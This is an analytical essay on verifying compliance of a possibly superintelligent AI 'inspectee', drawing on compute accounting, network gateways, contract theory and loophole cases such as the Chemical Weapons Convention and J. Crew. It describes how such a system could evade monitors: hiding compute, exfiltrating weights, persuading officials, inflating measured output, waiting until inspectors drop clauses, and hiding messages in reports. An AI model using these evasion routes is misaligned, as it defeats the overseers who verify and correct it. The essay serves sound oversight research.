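Energy is strictly conserved, and nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat. Power meters are cheap and accurate, and infrared images can reveal an undeclared data centre, much as Tarmiya's electricity supply exposed that site. But permitted work uses energy too, so an inspectee can replace it with forbidden work that uses the same amount without changing the meter reading. Ansari points out that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, and that nobody has published a false-alarm rate for them.

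Computation is closer to what an agreement is meant to limit. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) calculates it by multiplying a chip's peak speed, the share of that speed in use, the number of active seconds and the number of chips. For example, 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40 per cent for 30 days, perform about 10²⁵ operations, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities. If a customer split the job equally among five cloud companies, each would see only a fifth of it, so the proposal would have the companies share information. A company would also miss a third of the computation if it assumed that chips ran at 40 per cent of peak speed when the true figure was 60.

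Computation leaves nothing behind to weigh, so an inspector has to compare the total performed with the work the operator declared. Suppose a data centre performs 10²⁶ operations in a period and she can account for them with an error of 10 per cent, or 10²⁵. With a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, she detects a hidden job of 10²⁵ operations with probability 0.26, the same as for 2 kg of plutonium in the first plant. That probability is just high enough to deter the inspectee in the running example. Meters built into the chips might reduce the error, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Software can already recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy when the operator cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work.

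A more efficient algorithm would weaken the test further, and a superintelligence is the inspectee most likely to find one. If the hidden job took a tenth of the computation, the chance of detection would fall from 0.26 to 0.06, hardly above the false-alarm rate. Physics sets a minimum for the plutonium in a bomb, but nobody knows of a comparable minimum for the computation in a dangerous AI system.

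### Data and persuasion

Data do not meet the condition of conservation, because copying a model leaves the original in place. If someone sends the copy away, opening stock, receipts and closing stock still agree and the MUF is zero. The inspector therefore has to monitor what leaves. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that taps a data centre's network cables and records everything that passes, in a way that both sides can trust. She could also use such a device to limit outgoing data. At a limit of 10 gigabytes per day, a model of 1,000 gigabytes would take at least 100 days to get out. This method fails if data can leave by an unrecorded route. The machine that Yudkowsky imagined, which turns its own transistors into a radio, would bypass every cable. The proposal also does not cover undeclared computers, so someone else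 would have to look for them.

All these accounts are weakest against breaches that use very little of what they measure. Suppose an AI system persuades an official to relax the agreement with a 1,000-word message. At 10¹³ operations per word, the message takes 10¹⁶ operations, a billionth of the threshold in the AI Act, and fills a few kilobytes. The gateway records every word, but a persuasive message is no longer than a harmless one and uses no more energy. It sets off the alarm no more often than compliance does, so the test does not deter the inspectee. To catch the breach, someone would have to read the message and recognise its purpose, and the inspector would be judging methods again.

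Some effects of persuasion show up later in another account. If an official is persuaded to release chips or money, the chip registry or bank balance will show the loss, whatever the argument was. An inspector who counts the things she wants to protect is therefore safer than one who counts only the things a cheat might use. But if an official only changes his mind about whether the agreement is worth keeping, no stock falls. And if he also keeps the accounts, the inspector can no longer rely on the measurements.

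## Payment and penalty schemes that hold for unknown actions

An inspector who can measure an outcome can make the inspectee's income depend on it. If the inspectee earns more when the results are good for the inspector, it has less reason to choose harmful actions, including ones she has never thought of. Economists study such arrangements in contract theory, where a principal (here, the inspector's side) pays an agent (the inspectee) to do work.

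### A share of the output

In *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, Carroll (2015) studies a principal who sees the agent's output but not its actions. Each action has a cost to the agent and a probability distribution over outputs. The principal knows some of the actions, but the agent may have any number of others, to which she assigns no probabilities. Both care only about their expected payoffs. The principal judges each contract by the lowest expected payoff it could give her, assuming the agent always takes the action that is best for itself.

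Unlike a fully unaware inspector, this principal knows that her list may be incomplete. But she needs less information than the inspector who added a placeholder move, because she doesn't have to guess how likely an unknown action is or how much damage it does. She relies on the agent switching to an unknown action only if it gains by doing so.

Suppose the principal pays the agent a share a of the output, and let V be the agent's best average payoff from the known actions, after costs. Whatever else the agent can do, it can still take the best known action, so it gets at least V on average. Costs cannot be negative, so its average pay before costs is also at least V. The principal keeps 1 − a of the output, which is (1 − a)/a times the agent's pay, so she gets at least V(1 − a)/a on average. If the share is one third and a known action would give the agent an average of 400 after costs,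 she gets at least 800 on average.

If the only known action has an average output of 100 and a cost of 25, V is 100a − 25 and the guarantee is 125 − 100a − 25/a. The guarantee is highest at a share of 0.5, where it equals 25. In general, for a single known action with average output E and cost c, the best share is √(c/E) and the guarantee is (√E − √c)².

The principal cannot count on more than 25 with this contract. If the agent discovers a costless action with an average output just above 50, it earns just over 25 and switches, and her payoff falls from 50 to about 25. She may lose half of what she expected, but she cannot fall below the guarantee. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, therefore slightly overstates the link between the two payoffs by saying that an unknown action that benefits the agent also benefits the principal. Carroll's result would be the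 same if she thought that at most one action was missing from her list.

A principal who was sure her list was complete would offer a share of only 0.25, just enough to cover the agent's cost, and expect to keep 75. If the agent also had an unknown costless action with an output of 4, the agent would choose it, because it would give the agent 1 instead of 0, and the principal would get only 3.

### Why a target works less well

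Suppose the principal instead pays a bonus of 50 when reported output reaches 100, and the known action always produces 100. The agent again earns 25 from that action. But if the agent finds a way to make the report show 100 at a cost of 1 while producing nothing, it earns 49 and the principal loses 50. Paying a share of reported output would fail too, so the principal has to base pay on real output.

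A target can also be a poor choice when output is measured honestly. If the principal pays 50 for any output of 60 or more, the agent might find a costless action that produces 60 slightly more than half of the time and nothing otherwise. The agent would then earn just over 25 on average, and the principal would keep about 5.

Carroll proves that no other fixed payment rule has a higher guarantee than the best share. He starts with any rule and finds the average output and average pay that would be worst for the principal. He then draws a straight line through that point, keeping the line on or above the rule's payments at every output. The line is a payment rule that pays the agent at least as much as the old one, so the agent's fallback payoff is no lower. The principal's guarantee is no lower either. If the line includes a fixed payment, the principal can drop it without changing the agent's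 choice, which leaves a plain share.

*Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion for a principal who knows every action, its cost and its average output, but not how the output varies. This principal faces uncertainty but is aware of every action, so Carroll's theorem is the relevant one for breaches the inspector cannot conceive.

Paying the agent a share of what it produces can replace some auditing of its actions, because the agent itself compares the actions and rejects those that produce too little to be worthwhile.

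### Fines in proportion to damage

The same reasoning applies to penalties in the running example. Suppose the inspector measures the damage in each period and fines the inspectee 0.6 for every unit of it. K and U would each gain the inspectee 10 but incur a fine of 12, and the silent breach would gain it 2 but incur a fine of 2.4. The fine deters all three without a test for any of them, and in general it deters every breach whose gain is less than 0.6 times its damage. If the inspector raised the rate to 1, only breaches whose gain exceeds their damage would remain attractive.

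The fine works only up to the largest enforceable penalty. If that is 30, as in the example, a rate of 0.6 covers damage of up to 50. A breach the inspector has not conceived of, which gains the inspectee 40 and does 2,000 in damage, would still be worth committing.

Carroll assumes limited liability, meaning that the agent cannot pay the principal anything. If the agent could pay, the principal could sell the agent the whole output for a fixed price of 75, the surplus from the known action, and unknown actions would no longer concern her. Under limited liability, she has to reward good results instead of fining bad ones. In the running example, she could pay 12 for a period without damage and 0.6 less for each unit of damage, down to nothing at 20 units. The inspectee would then get 12 for complying, 11.6 for the silent breach, and 10 for K or U. The scheme would cost her less than the 20.5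 she loses to U in every period, but much more than the 3 that the agreement was worth to her in the earlier decision about signing.

### What the guarantee needs

The guarantee holds only if the principal measures output accurately. If the agent can inflate the reading by at most 10, the guarantee in Carroll's example falls from 25 to no less than 15. If the agent can inflate it by any amount, there is no guarantee, and no one can say how far a superintelligence could inflate it. An agent paid half the measured output, for example, would earn 500 from a false reading of 1,000 while producing nothing.

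The measured output also has to include everything the principal cares about. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares an AI system's reward function to an incomplete contract, and attributes misalignment to differences between the specified reward and what people value. Paying a share of the specified reward does not reduce those differences. For example, if an AI system persuades an official to weaken the agreement and no measured quantity falls, its pay stays the same.

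The agent must also value its share more than anything else an action might bring it. Carroll's model can allow for modest private benefits by treating them as negative costs. If an unknown action could give the agent a private benefit of up to 24, the best share in the example rises to 0.7 and the guarantee falls to 9. If the benefit could reach 75, no contract guarantees the principal anything. Carroll therefore calls the model unsuitable when the agent might be able to steal all the output. A superintelligence that could free itself from the agreement might likewise gain more than any share could offer.

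The principal can guarantee herself more if she knows something about the unknown actions. Carroll extends the model to a principal who knows the minimum cost to the agent of producing any given output. If every unit of output costs the agent at least 0.1, a share of 0.5 guarantees the principal about 31 instead of 25. Physical limits could set such a minimum even for methods nobody has thought of, but only where the agent itself bears the cost.

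### Harm without a floor

The guarantee also assumes that output cannot fall below zero. Suppose it can, and the principal pays half of any positive output and nothing when output is negative. The agent finds a costless action that produces either 200 or −10,000, with equal chances. The agent would receive 100 half of the time, or 50 on average, compared with 25 from the known action, so it takes the gamble. The principal's average payoff is then −4,950. Her payoff is no longer a fixed multiple of the agent's pay, because the agent shares the gains but not the losses.

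Investment funds have a similar problem. *Repeated Contracting with Multiple Non-Myopic Agents* (2024) gives the example of a fund manager whose results are measured against an index fund, so they are negative when the manager does worse than the index. If the manager's pay were simply a share of those results, the manager would then owe the client money, which limited liability rules out.

If the harm has a known limit L, the principal can restore the link by paying the agent a share of everything above −L. She then pays the agent partly for not doing harm. In the example, the best guarantee becomes 125 − 10√(100 + L), which is 15 when L is 21 and zero when L is 56.25. When L is 10,000, the best share is about 0.05, so the agent earns about 500 for the known action that produces 100, and the guarantee is about −880.

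She would sign such a contract only if the agent could do the damage even without one, because she could then lose the full 10,000 by paying it nothing. An inspector dealing with a superintelligence that already exists may be in that position. The payment could then be worthwhile, since the guaranteed loss grows only with the square root of L. But she needs to know L, which must be finite for any contract to limit her loss, and she needs something to pay with that the inspectee wants.

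*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) lists the "vast and dynamic action spaces" of AI agents among the challenges that researchers have only begun to address. Carroll's worst-case analysis already covers vast sets of actions. It is harder to deal with an agent whose actions can change the measurement or the size of the possible loss.

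### Improving the guarantee

A principal who can rule out some possibilities can sometimes guarantee herself more than 25. For example, she can draw the share at random. *Optimal Robust Contract Design* (Peng and Tang, 2024) derives the best way to do this. In the example, she draws a share between 0 and about 0.62, and her guarantee rises to about 38. This works because no single unknown action is the worst for every share. A costless action with an output of 50 hurts her at a share of 0.5, but at 0.6 it pays the agent only 30, while the known action pays 35.

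The gain disappears if new actions can appear after the draw. Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, think it reasonable to assume that none can when the agent's options depend on a physical process that the draw does not affect. But a superintelligence could see its share and then look for an action to suit it, so 25 is the safer figure. Kambhampati and colleagues also show that the principal gains nothing by letting the agent choose from a menu of contracts, even though the agent knows its own options.

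Hiring two agents can help if the principal knows that they are alike and cannot affect each other's work. Kambhampati (2024) gives an example in *Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent and Identical Agents*. On the scale used here, each agent can succeed for certain at a cost of 25, each success is worth 100, and each agent also has one unknown action. Paying 50 for each success guarantees the principal 25 per agent, as before. Paying each agent 50 only when both succeed guarantees 37.5 per agent, because if both switch to an action that often fails, each also loses pay when the other fails. With many unknown actions, the agents may rely on each other's effort, but the best contract still ties each agent's pay to the other's result. Two copies of one AI system would be alike, but the principal could hardly be sure that they were independent.

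The principal might also learn about unknown actions by watching the agent. *Robust Contracts with Exploration* (Liu, 2022) studies a principal who hires a series of agents and sees the action each one chooses, including its cost and probabilities of success. How valuable these observations are depends on how she thinks the next agent's actions relate to the last one's. The table applies Liu's formulas to the known action with an output of 100 and a cost of 25, over two equally important periods.

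| What the principal considers possible | Best first share | Guarantee for both periods |
|---|---|---|
| The second agent's unknown actions may be entirely different | 0.50 | 50.0 |
| The second agent has all the first one's actions and perhaps new ones | 0.55 | 61.1 |
| Both agents have exactly the same actions | 0.46 | 64.7 |

If the unknown actions may be entirely different in the second period, the principal learns nothing useful from the first and repeats Carroll's contract. If old actions remain available, she offers the agent a larger share in the first period. The known action then pays the agent more, so an unknown action has to be more productive for the agent to prefer it. In the worst case, the agent chooses an action with an output of about 67 and a cost of about 7. The principal gets 30.6 from that action and, because she now knows it, can guarantee herself another 30.6 in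 the second period.

If the actions never change, the principal also learns from what the first agent did not choose. No available action can have been better for that agent under the first contract, so she can offer the same contract again and be sure of at least the same payoff. She can also raise the agent's share slightly so that it takes the action she originally knew about. Both options are worth more to her if she kept more of the output at first, so she starts by offering the agent a smaller share than in Carroll's contract.

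Patience does not always make exploration more valuable. When old actions remain and new ones may appear, the best first-period share returns to 0.5 as the principal comes to care almost entirely about the second period. In the worst case, the action she discovers is then hardly better than the one she already knew.

A superintelligence that keeps inventing actions does not fit the assumption behind the highest figure in the table. It might fit the assumption behind the middle figure if it never loses an old action. But Liu acknowledges that letting the principal see the chosen action so completely is a strong assumption, and each agent in the model cares only about its own period. A single inspectee that expects to continue could avoid its best actions while the inspector is learning. Liu also keeps Carroll's assumption that output cannot fall below zero. If the first unknown action is the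 gamble on −10,000, the principal may learn of it only from the loss.

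## Lists of forbidden acts, catch-all clauses and lists of permitted acts

Outcome tests and payment schemes rely on measurement, but some breaches may not lower any measured quantity, so the drafters also have to say in words which acts break the agreement. They can list the forbidden acts, write a catch-all clause that forbids every act with a certain purpose or result, or list the permitted acts and forbid everything else.

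A list of forbidden acts is the easiest to apply, because the inspector knows what she is looking for. But in the running example, a list that names only K leaves U legal. Even if the inspector found out about U, she could not impose the penalty of 30 until someone added U to the list.

A catch-all clause that forbids any damaging act makes U a breach before anyone has thought of it. The inspector still has to notice U and then convince whoever rules on the case that the clause covers U. Suppose she notices U half the time and wins 40 per cent of those cases. The chance of a penalty is then 0.2, which is below the deterrence threshold of 0.25, so the inspectee commits U.

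With a list of permitted acts, the inspector only has to show that an act is not on the list and no longer has to argue about its purpose or results. If this raised her success rate to 60 per cent, the chance of a penalty would be 0.3 and U would no longer be worthwhile. But she has to decide beforehand that each permitted act is safe, and she may be unaware of some of what it can do.

### The ban on chemical weapons

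The Chemical Weapons Convention combines lists with a catch-all clause, the general purpose criterion. The clause makes every toxic chemical a chemical weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. A chemical counts as toxic if its action on living things can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals, so the clause covers poisons that nobody has invented yet. A negotiating draft from the Conference on Disarmament applied the definition to toxic chemicals of any origin, however people make them. *Fundamental Provisions*, by India's National Authority for the Convention, gives the permitted purposes as peaceful uses such as medicine and farming, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not rely on toxicity, and law enforcement.

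Inspectors cannot check the intentions behind every chemical, so routine verification follows three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with few or no known uses except as weapons or as ingredients for them. Countries have to declare the facilities that make these chemicals, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects those facilities. According to the text published by the Parliament of Canada, the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". A poison on no schedule is still illegal as a weapon, but nobody has to declare it and inspectors don't routinely look for it.

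The Novichok nerve agents fell into this gap. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) reports that the Soviet Union developed them during the Cold War and that Western governments knew about them by the 1990s. Those governments kept them out of the negotiations to protect intelligence sources and avoid advertising a new class of poison. The Novichoks were therefore a known omission from a list rather than a breach nobody had conceived of. By contrast, *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) reports that the OPCW's scientific advisers considered the subject in 2011 but had no information that could confirm what others had published.

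In March 2018 someone used a Novichok against the former Russian agent Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. That June, two residents of nearby Amesbury found a discarded perfume bottle containing the poison, and one of them, Dawn Sturgess, died. Britain accused Russia, which denied any involvement.

The attacks led to the first change to the schedules since the convention began. OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records the approval of a proposal from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands that defined two families of compounds by a common core with variable branches. Kelle gives an estimate of 300 billion possible structures in these families, not counting those with ring-shaped branches. Russia's version of the two families covered seven structures. The member states also approved most of the Russian proposal, and OPCW's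 *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) gives 7 June 2020 as the date both sets of changes took effect.

The delay gave any violator time to prepare. Countries did not have to declare facilities they had already dismantled. In April 2018, a month after the attack on the Skripals, Russia announced that it would demolish the institute where former Soviet scientists say the Novichoks originated.

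An entry that covers 300 billion structures is almost a small catch-all clause, but it was still too narrow. In August 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that was again on no schedule. The OPCW found that it combined features of two of the new entries, one of which named only one compound. That April, Costanzi and Koblentz had recommended that the member states extend the single-compound entry to a whole family and add a related family, to avoid "dangerous loopholes", so experts had seen roughly where the list was incomplete. Kelle concludes that no list, however long, will ever be complete.

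The general purpose criterion covered all of these poisons, so other countries could call their use a breach without waiting for an amendment. It was less useful to inspectors trying to find the poisons before they were used. Kelle notes that an official who comes across a chemical may be unable to tell what someone intends to do with it. Even matching a chemical to a listed family requires a chemist.

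Enforcing the clause is also hard. In October 2021, 45 countries put formal questions to Russia about Navalny's poisoning, and Russia's reply did not address them. He died in a Russian prison in 2024. The *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (Government of Sweden, 2026) reported that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a toxin found in South American frogs, and that poisoning had very probably killed him. The Czech Republic (2026) called this a grave breach and supported a formal request for clarification. According to the Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’*, Russia denied the accusation and argued that epibatidine falls outside the convention, so the OPCW cannot consider it. The convention's definition of a toxic chemical counts against this argument, because it covers any chemical that can kill by poisoning. But Russia could hardly have made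 the argument if Schedule 1 had named epibatidine.

### When a list weakens a catch-all clause

In 1788 James Iredell, a future Supreme Court justice, argued against adding a bill of rights to the US constitution. He said that if the document listed some rights, people would conclude that the government could infringe all the others. Adding a sentence saying that the list is not exhaustive, like the one in the chemical weapons schedules, may not help. Chung and Fortnow, in *Loopholes*, show why with a game between a legislator and a judge.

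The legislator writes a law and dies. Much later, a judge has to decide whether an act is legal. The legislator would have considered some acts good and others bad. There are many good acts but only one or two bad ones, with equal probability. The act before the judge is equally likely to be good or bad. The legislator has time to think of only one or two acts, and he knows he may have missed some.

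Any law the lawmaker writes contains a catch-all clause that makes unfair acts illegal. He can also list specific acts he has thought of, and the judge must follow that list. If an act is not on the list, she can rule on it at once or examine it carefully first. She wants to rule as he would have wished, but examining the act takes effort.

Suppose the judge rules wrongly 10 per cent of the time even after a careful examination, and the effort is as bad for her as a 15 per cent chance of a wrong ruling. Examining an act is then as bad for her as a 25 per cent chance of a wrong ruling. If the law contains only the catch-all clause, an immediate ruling would be wrong half of the time, so she examines the act. If the law also names one bad act, at most one in five of the unlisted acts that come before her is bad. She then allows them all without an examination, because she will be wrong at most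 20 per cent of the time.

Suppose a legislator has thought of one act, which is bad. If he lists it, the judge makes a mistake only when a second bad act exists, which has a probability of one half, and comes before her, which then has a probability of one quarter, so the chance of a mistake is 0.125. If he lists nothing, she examines everything and the chance is 0.1. He therefore does best to list nothing, even though she will sometimes allow the bad act he knew about. Only a legislator who has thought of two bad acts, and so of all of them, writes a list. Chung and Fortnow call this a loophole equilibrium, and it is the game's only equilibrium with these numbers.

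A statement that the list is incomplete leaves the equilibrium unchanged. In this example, the judge would skip the examination even if she believed the statement, because most unlisted acts would still be good. If examinations were slightly less burdensome, she would examine unlisted acts if she knew the legislator had thought of very little, but not if she knew the legislator had thought of more. Both types of legislator want her to examine those acts and can add the statement equally easily, so she learns nothing from it. An empty list is more convincing because a legislator who knew all the bad acts would lose by leaving them out.

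The judge in this game considers what the legislator had thought of, instead of assuming that he meant to allow whatever he did not mention. Chung and Fortnow defend this model of the judge with a Supreme Court case from 1892. A statute forbade bringing foreigners to the United States under contract for any kind of work. It made exceptions for actors, lecturers and servants, among others, but not for pastors. The court still allowed a New York church to hire an English pastor, and on one reading it did so because the legislators had not thought of pastors. Chung and Fortnow admit that the justices may instead have favoured religion over the law.

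The result also depends on the legislator not caring about the judge's effort. If he cared about it as much as she does, he would list every bad act he knew and trust her with the rest. Drafters of an agreement could bring the judges' interests closer to their own by paying the judges for their time and making them publish their reasons, since the judge in the model can skip the examination only because nobody sees whether she does it.

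Two further points cast doubt on whether inspectors should leave known breaches off a list. First, doing so helps only if the judge's examination is right more than seven times out of eight. If it were wrong 20 per cent of the time, the legislator would list the bad act he knew, because listing it would give a mistake rate of 12.5 per cent rather than 20. Human judges might do worse than that with an act they barely understood, which could happen if the inspectee were a superintelligence. Second, acts in the model come up at random, whereas an inspectee that could choose would pick the unlisted bad act whenever one existed. A judge who expected this would have good reason to examine unlisted acts.

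The chemical weapons case fits the theory only in part. Many governments treated the unlisted Novichoks as chemical weapons, so the lists did not stop them from applying the catch-all clause after an attack. But the OPCW had directed its routine inspections at the listed chemicals, as the theory would predict when examining everything else takes effort.

### Why people drop rules that work

California once required motorcyclists to "wear helmets", and some strapped the helmets to their arms. The state rewrote the law to require the helmet to be on the rider's head. Jehiel and Newman (2009), in another paper called *Loopholes*, ask why people who write rules keep making such mistakes even after others have found and corrected them.

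In their model, a principal hires an agent for a project that earns her 0.8 if it succeeds. The agent's effort e is the probability of success and costs him e²/2. In the good state of the world, he can only work or be idle. In the bad state, he can also put his effort into cheating, which gives him a private benefit of 0.7 per unit and gives her nothing. She does not know which state she is in.

If she pays w for a success, an agent who cannot cheat chooses an effort of w, and she expects to earn w(0.8 − w). Her best payment is 0.4, which earns her 0.16. In the bad state, an agent with this contract would cheat, since 0.7 is more than 0.4, and she would earn nothing. Paying 0.7 would prevent this but earn her only 0.07. She does better to keep the payment at 0.4 and add a clause against cheating, which costs 0.08 to monitor and leaves her with 0.08. The open contract, without the clause,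 is therefore worth 0.16 in the good state and 0 in the bad state, and the tight one, with the clause, is worth 0.08 in both. She prefers the open contract if she gives the good state a probability above 0.5.

Before she writes her contract, the principal observes one earlier agent at random. She sees whether he cheats, but not what his contract says. If he cheats, she knows that cheating is possible and adds the clause. If he does not cheat, either cheating is impossible or his contract prevents it.

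Suppose the state is bad and a share x of the contracts is open. Agents cheat only under the open contracts, so a share x of the next principals see cheating and write tight contracts. The other 1 − x see none and write open ones. The share of open contracts stays constant across generations when x = 1 − x, which means half of the contracts are open.

A principal who initially gives the good state a probability of 0.4 and sees no cheating raises her estimate to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), or about 0.57. She then leaves the clause out, although she would have included it if she had observed nobody. Because tight contracts prevent cheating, later principals no longer see why they need them. With these payoffs, this loophole equilibrium exists whenever the initial probability of the good state is above one third.

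When the initial probability is below 0.5, there is also an equilibrium in which everyone always writes tight contracts, even if cheating is impossible. At a probability of 0.4, the principals earn 0.08 on average in that equilibrium and 0.088 in the loophole equilibrium. The open contracts hurt some principals, but others learn from them whether the clause is necessary.

Observing more agents reduces the share of open contracts only slowly. If each principal observed ten, about one contract in six would still be open in the bad state. If everyone observes only current agents, and initially thinks cheating unlikely enough to leave the clause out, the whole population can end up alternating between open and tight contracts. If each principal instead observes agents from different periods, the share of open contracts stabilizes.

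Principals would learn more by reading earlier contracts, provided they knew the reason for each clause. Jehiel and Newman give the example of a ban on gathering in the coffee room, which might be meant to stop idle talk or to prevent exposure to asbestos in the ceiling. An inspectorate could avoid some of this confusion by recording which breach each term is meant to prevent and the evidence for it.

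These principals know every way an agent might cheat and are unsure only about which ways are possible, so they are uncertain rather than unaware. The model therefore does not explain how an inspector would come to think of U. It describes how she might later lose interest in U because her own rule was working, whereas in self-confirming play she never discovers the breach. Schipper's discovery processes assume that a player's awareness never shrinks, but an inspectorate can lose awareness when its staff changes. If it drops a clause without recording why it was there, later inspectors may again be unaware of the breach.

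In Jehiel and Newman's basic model, each agent works for one period and cheats whenever he can, which warns the next principals. Jehiel and Newman also consider agents who only sometimes discover how to cheat. If agents discovered it 80 per cent of the time in the bad state, the share of open contracts would rise from 50 to about 56 per cent. An inspectee that expected to be around for many years could encourage this by holding back until its inspectors removed the clause.

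### Why longer contracts have more loopholes

Drafters who keep every term face another problem, because terms can interact. In 2016 the clothing company J. Crew moved trademarks worth $250 million out of reach of lenders who held them as security. *Loopholes in Complex Contracts*, by Ayotte and Badawi, explains that the company relied on a combination of exceptions in its 87,000-word loan agreement. One exception let it invest up to $150 million in a certain type of subsidiary. Another let such subsidiaries invest without limit what they had received. The drafters had meant to help the company invest abroad without unnecessary tax, but J. Crew claimed that the exceptions also allowed it to pass the trademarks to a subsidiary that the lenders' restrictions did not cover.

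To find out why experienced lawyers leave such flaws, Ayotte and Badawi simulated the evolution of contracts. An agent moves around a board of 100 squares that contains good and bad investments, and he wants to take all of them. Each good investment he takes adds 10 points to the contract's score, and each bad one subtracts 40. The contract has 128 terms. Each term covers a situation the agent might find on his own square and the four next to it, and either specifies his move or lets him choose. The terms cannot distinguish good investments from bad ones directly, but they can evolve to use the fact that bad ones usually lie just east of good ones.

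The simulation starts with 200 random contracts. After each round, it combines the terms of pairs of contracts, favouring those with high scores, and occasionally changes a term at random. This imitates lawyers who start from contracts that have worked before. The table shows averages over 100 runs.

| | Generation 50 | Generation 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Squares the agent visits | 12.9 | 20.2 |
| Good investments | 1.32 | 2.95 |
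| Bad investments | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Score | 9.3 | 21.9 |
| Score after a mistake in one important term | −9.2 | −22.6 |

Early contracts avoid bad investments by keeping the agent from exploring. A typical one lets him take a single good investment and then makes him walk in a small square for the rest of the round. Later contracts steer him past bad investments better, so they can let him explore more of the board. But he then meets more kinds of situations, so more of the contract's terms apply, and a mistake in any of those terms could cause a large loss.

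Mistakes also do more damage in later contracts. In the last row of the table, Ayotte and Badawi take a term that normally keeps the agent away from an isolated investment, which is usually a bad one, and change it to let him decide. The change loses 18.5 points in generation 50 and 44.5 in generation 300, because the agent in the later contract reaches more of these investments.

The simulated drafters have no foresight, and Ayotte and Badawi acknowledge that real lawyers would prevent some of the mistakes. However, the simulated agent does not search the contract for flaws, whereas J. Crew's advisers did, and a superintelligence could do so far more thoroughly. The simulation supports the claim that a given mistake does more harm in a more permissive contract, but it cannot show how many mistakes a real agreement would contain.

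Other terms capped how much J. Crew could invest, which limited its lenders' losses. A cap like this resembles an outcome test, since the lenders did not need to foresee how the company would transfer the trademarks. High-yield bonds typically lack such caps, so the same loophole is more dangerous in them.

### Permitting only approved acts

A list of permitted acts can have loopholes even when every act on it looks harmless. The exceptions J. Crew used, for example, were permissions. The trick with the Munich ticket machine worked the same way, since the operator permitted passengers to press every key.

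The number of combinations grows faster than the number of permitted acts. In an invented example, each permitted act is worth 0.3 per period to the inspector's side, and any two have a 0.1 per cent chance of combining into a breach that does 20 in damage. Ten acts form 45 pairs, so the list is worth 3 − 0.9 = 2.1. The value peaks at 2.4 with 15 or 16 acts and falls to zero at 31. If larger combinations can also be harmful, the best list is even shorter.

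The inspector can shorten the list of permitted acts only by giving up useful ones. The contracts in generation 50 of the simulation avoided most bad investments but took fewer than half as many good ones as the later contracts. With a superintelligence, the inspector would lose most on the proposals she did not understand. An 11th-century householder who permitted only familiar ways of cooling a house would have approved water from the river and rejected an air conditioner. If an act is worth 0.3 units and might hide a breach that does 20 units of damage, the inspector should permit it only if she puts the chance of a breach below 1.5 per cent, and she could rarely be that confident about an act she did not understand.

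Even an act that the inspector understands can be a problem, because she approves a description and the inspectee performs a physical act. The motorcyclists who wore helmets on their arms arguably did what the words required. California closed that gap by specifying where the helmet goes, how the rider fastens it and how well it must fit. But any act has physical effects that its description leaves out. For example, Yudkowsky's tic-tac-toe machine makes only legal moves while its transistors send radio signals. A proof that an act complies with the agreement also misses such effects if it covers only what the description mentions.

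The inspector can narrow the gap by fixing the form of an act as well as its content. Suppose an AI system is allowed to write 1,000-word reports. If it chooses each word from a vocabulary of 10,000, a report can carry up to about 13,000 bits of information. If the system can only choose one of four set answers to each question, and a separate device sends the answers at fixed times, 100 answers carry at most 200 bits, which leaves far less room for a hidden message or a persuasive argument. The limit does not cover signals that leave by another route. The system could also still choose its answers to steer whoever acts on them, and that person would have no explanation to check.

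## Making the inspectee or an informant reveal what the inspector has not conceived

The inspectee may know of breaches that the drafters of an agreement do not, however they word it. The inspector could try to learn about these from the inspectee or a third party. She could also demand a proof that an act is not a breach.

### Why silence usually gives a party away

Suppose the damage an inspectee does in a period is 0, 10 or 20, each equally likely. The inspector cannot measure it, so she charges 0.6 per unit of damage she expects, the same rate as the earlier fine. The inspectee can prove the true figure or say nothing.

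If every inspectee kept quiet, the inspector would expect damage of 10 and charge 6. An inspectee that did no damage would rather prove it and pay nothing. Silence then means the damage was 10 or 20, so she expects 15 and charges 9. Now an inspectee that did damage of 10 also prefers to prove it, because it then pays only 6. Only those that did damage of 20 stay silent, and she charges them 12, the same as if they had confessed.

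Economists call this unravelling, and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts proved a version of it in 1986. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2021), in *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-form Games with Unawareness*, analyse it with a seller who can certify the quality of her goods and a buyer who decides how much to buy. They prove that the seller reveals everything if the buyer is cautious, meaning he gives some probability to every strategy the seller might reasonably be using. An incautious buyer could take a vague certificate to mean the best quality it allows, and the seller would then gain by being vague.

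Heifetz and colleagues then add a feature that the buyer has never thought of. It makes low-quality goods worse and high-quality goods better. The table shows their example with invented quantities.

| Goods | Quantity a fully aware buyer wants | Quantity an unaware buyer wants |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality, with the feature | 2 | 4 |
| Low quality, without it | 4 | 4 |
| High quality, without it | 6 | 6 |
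| High quality, with the feature | 8 | 6 |

A seller of high-quality goods with the feature mentions it and sells 8 units instead of 6. A seller of low-quality goods with the feature doesn't mention it and sells 4 units instead of 2. The buyer asked about quality and got a full answer, so he doesn't notice that the seller left anything out. If he knew about the feature, he would take the seller's silence about it as a bad sign. Heifetz and colleagues report that experiments by Li and Schipper give this prediction some support.

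An inspector is worse off than this buyer, who at least hears about the feature from some sellers. An inspector who is unaware of U already treats every inspectee as if it did not commit U. An honest inspectee therefore gains nothing by proving that it does not commit U, and a dishonest one would lose by mentioning it.

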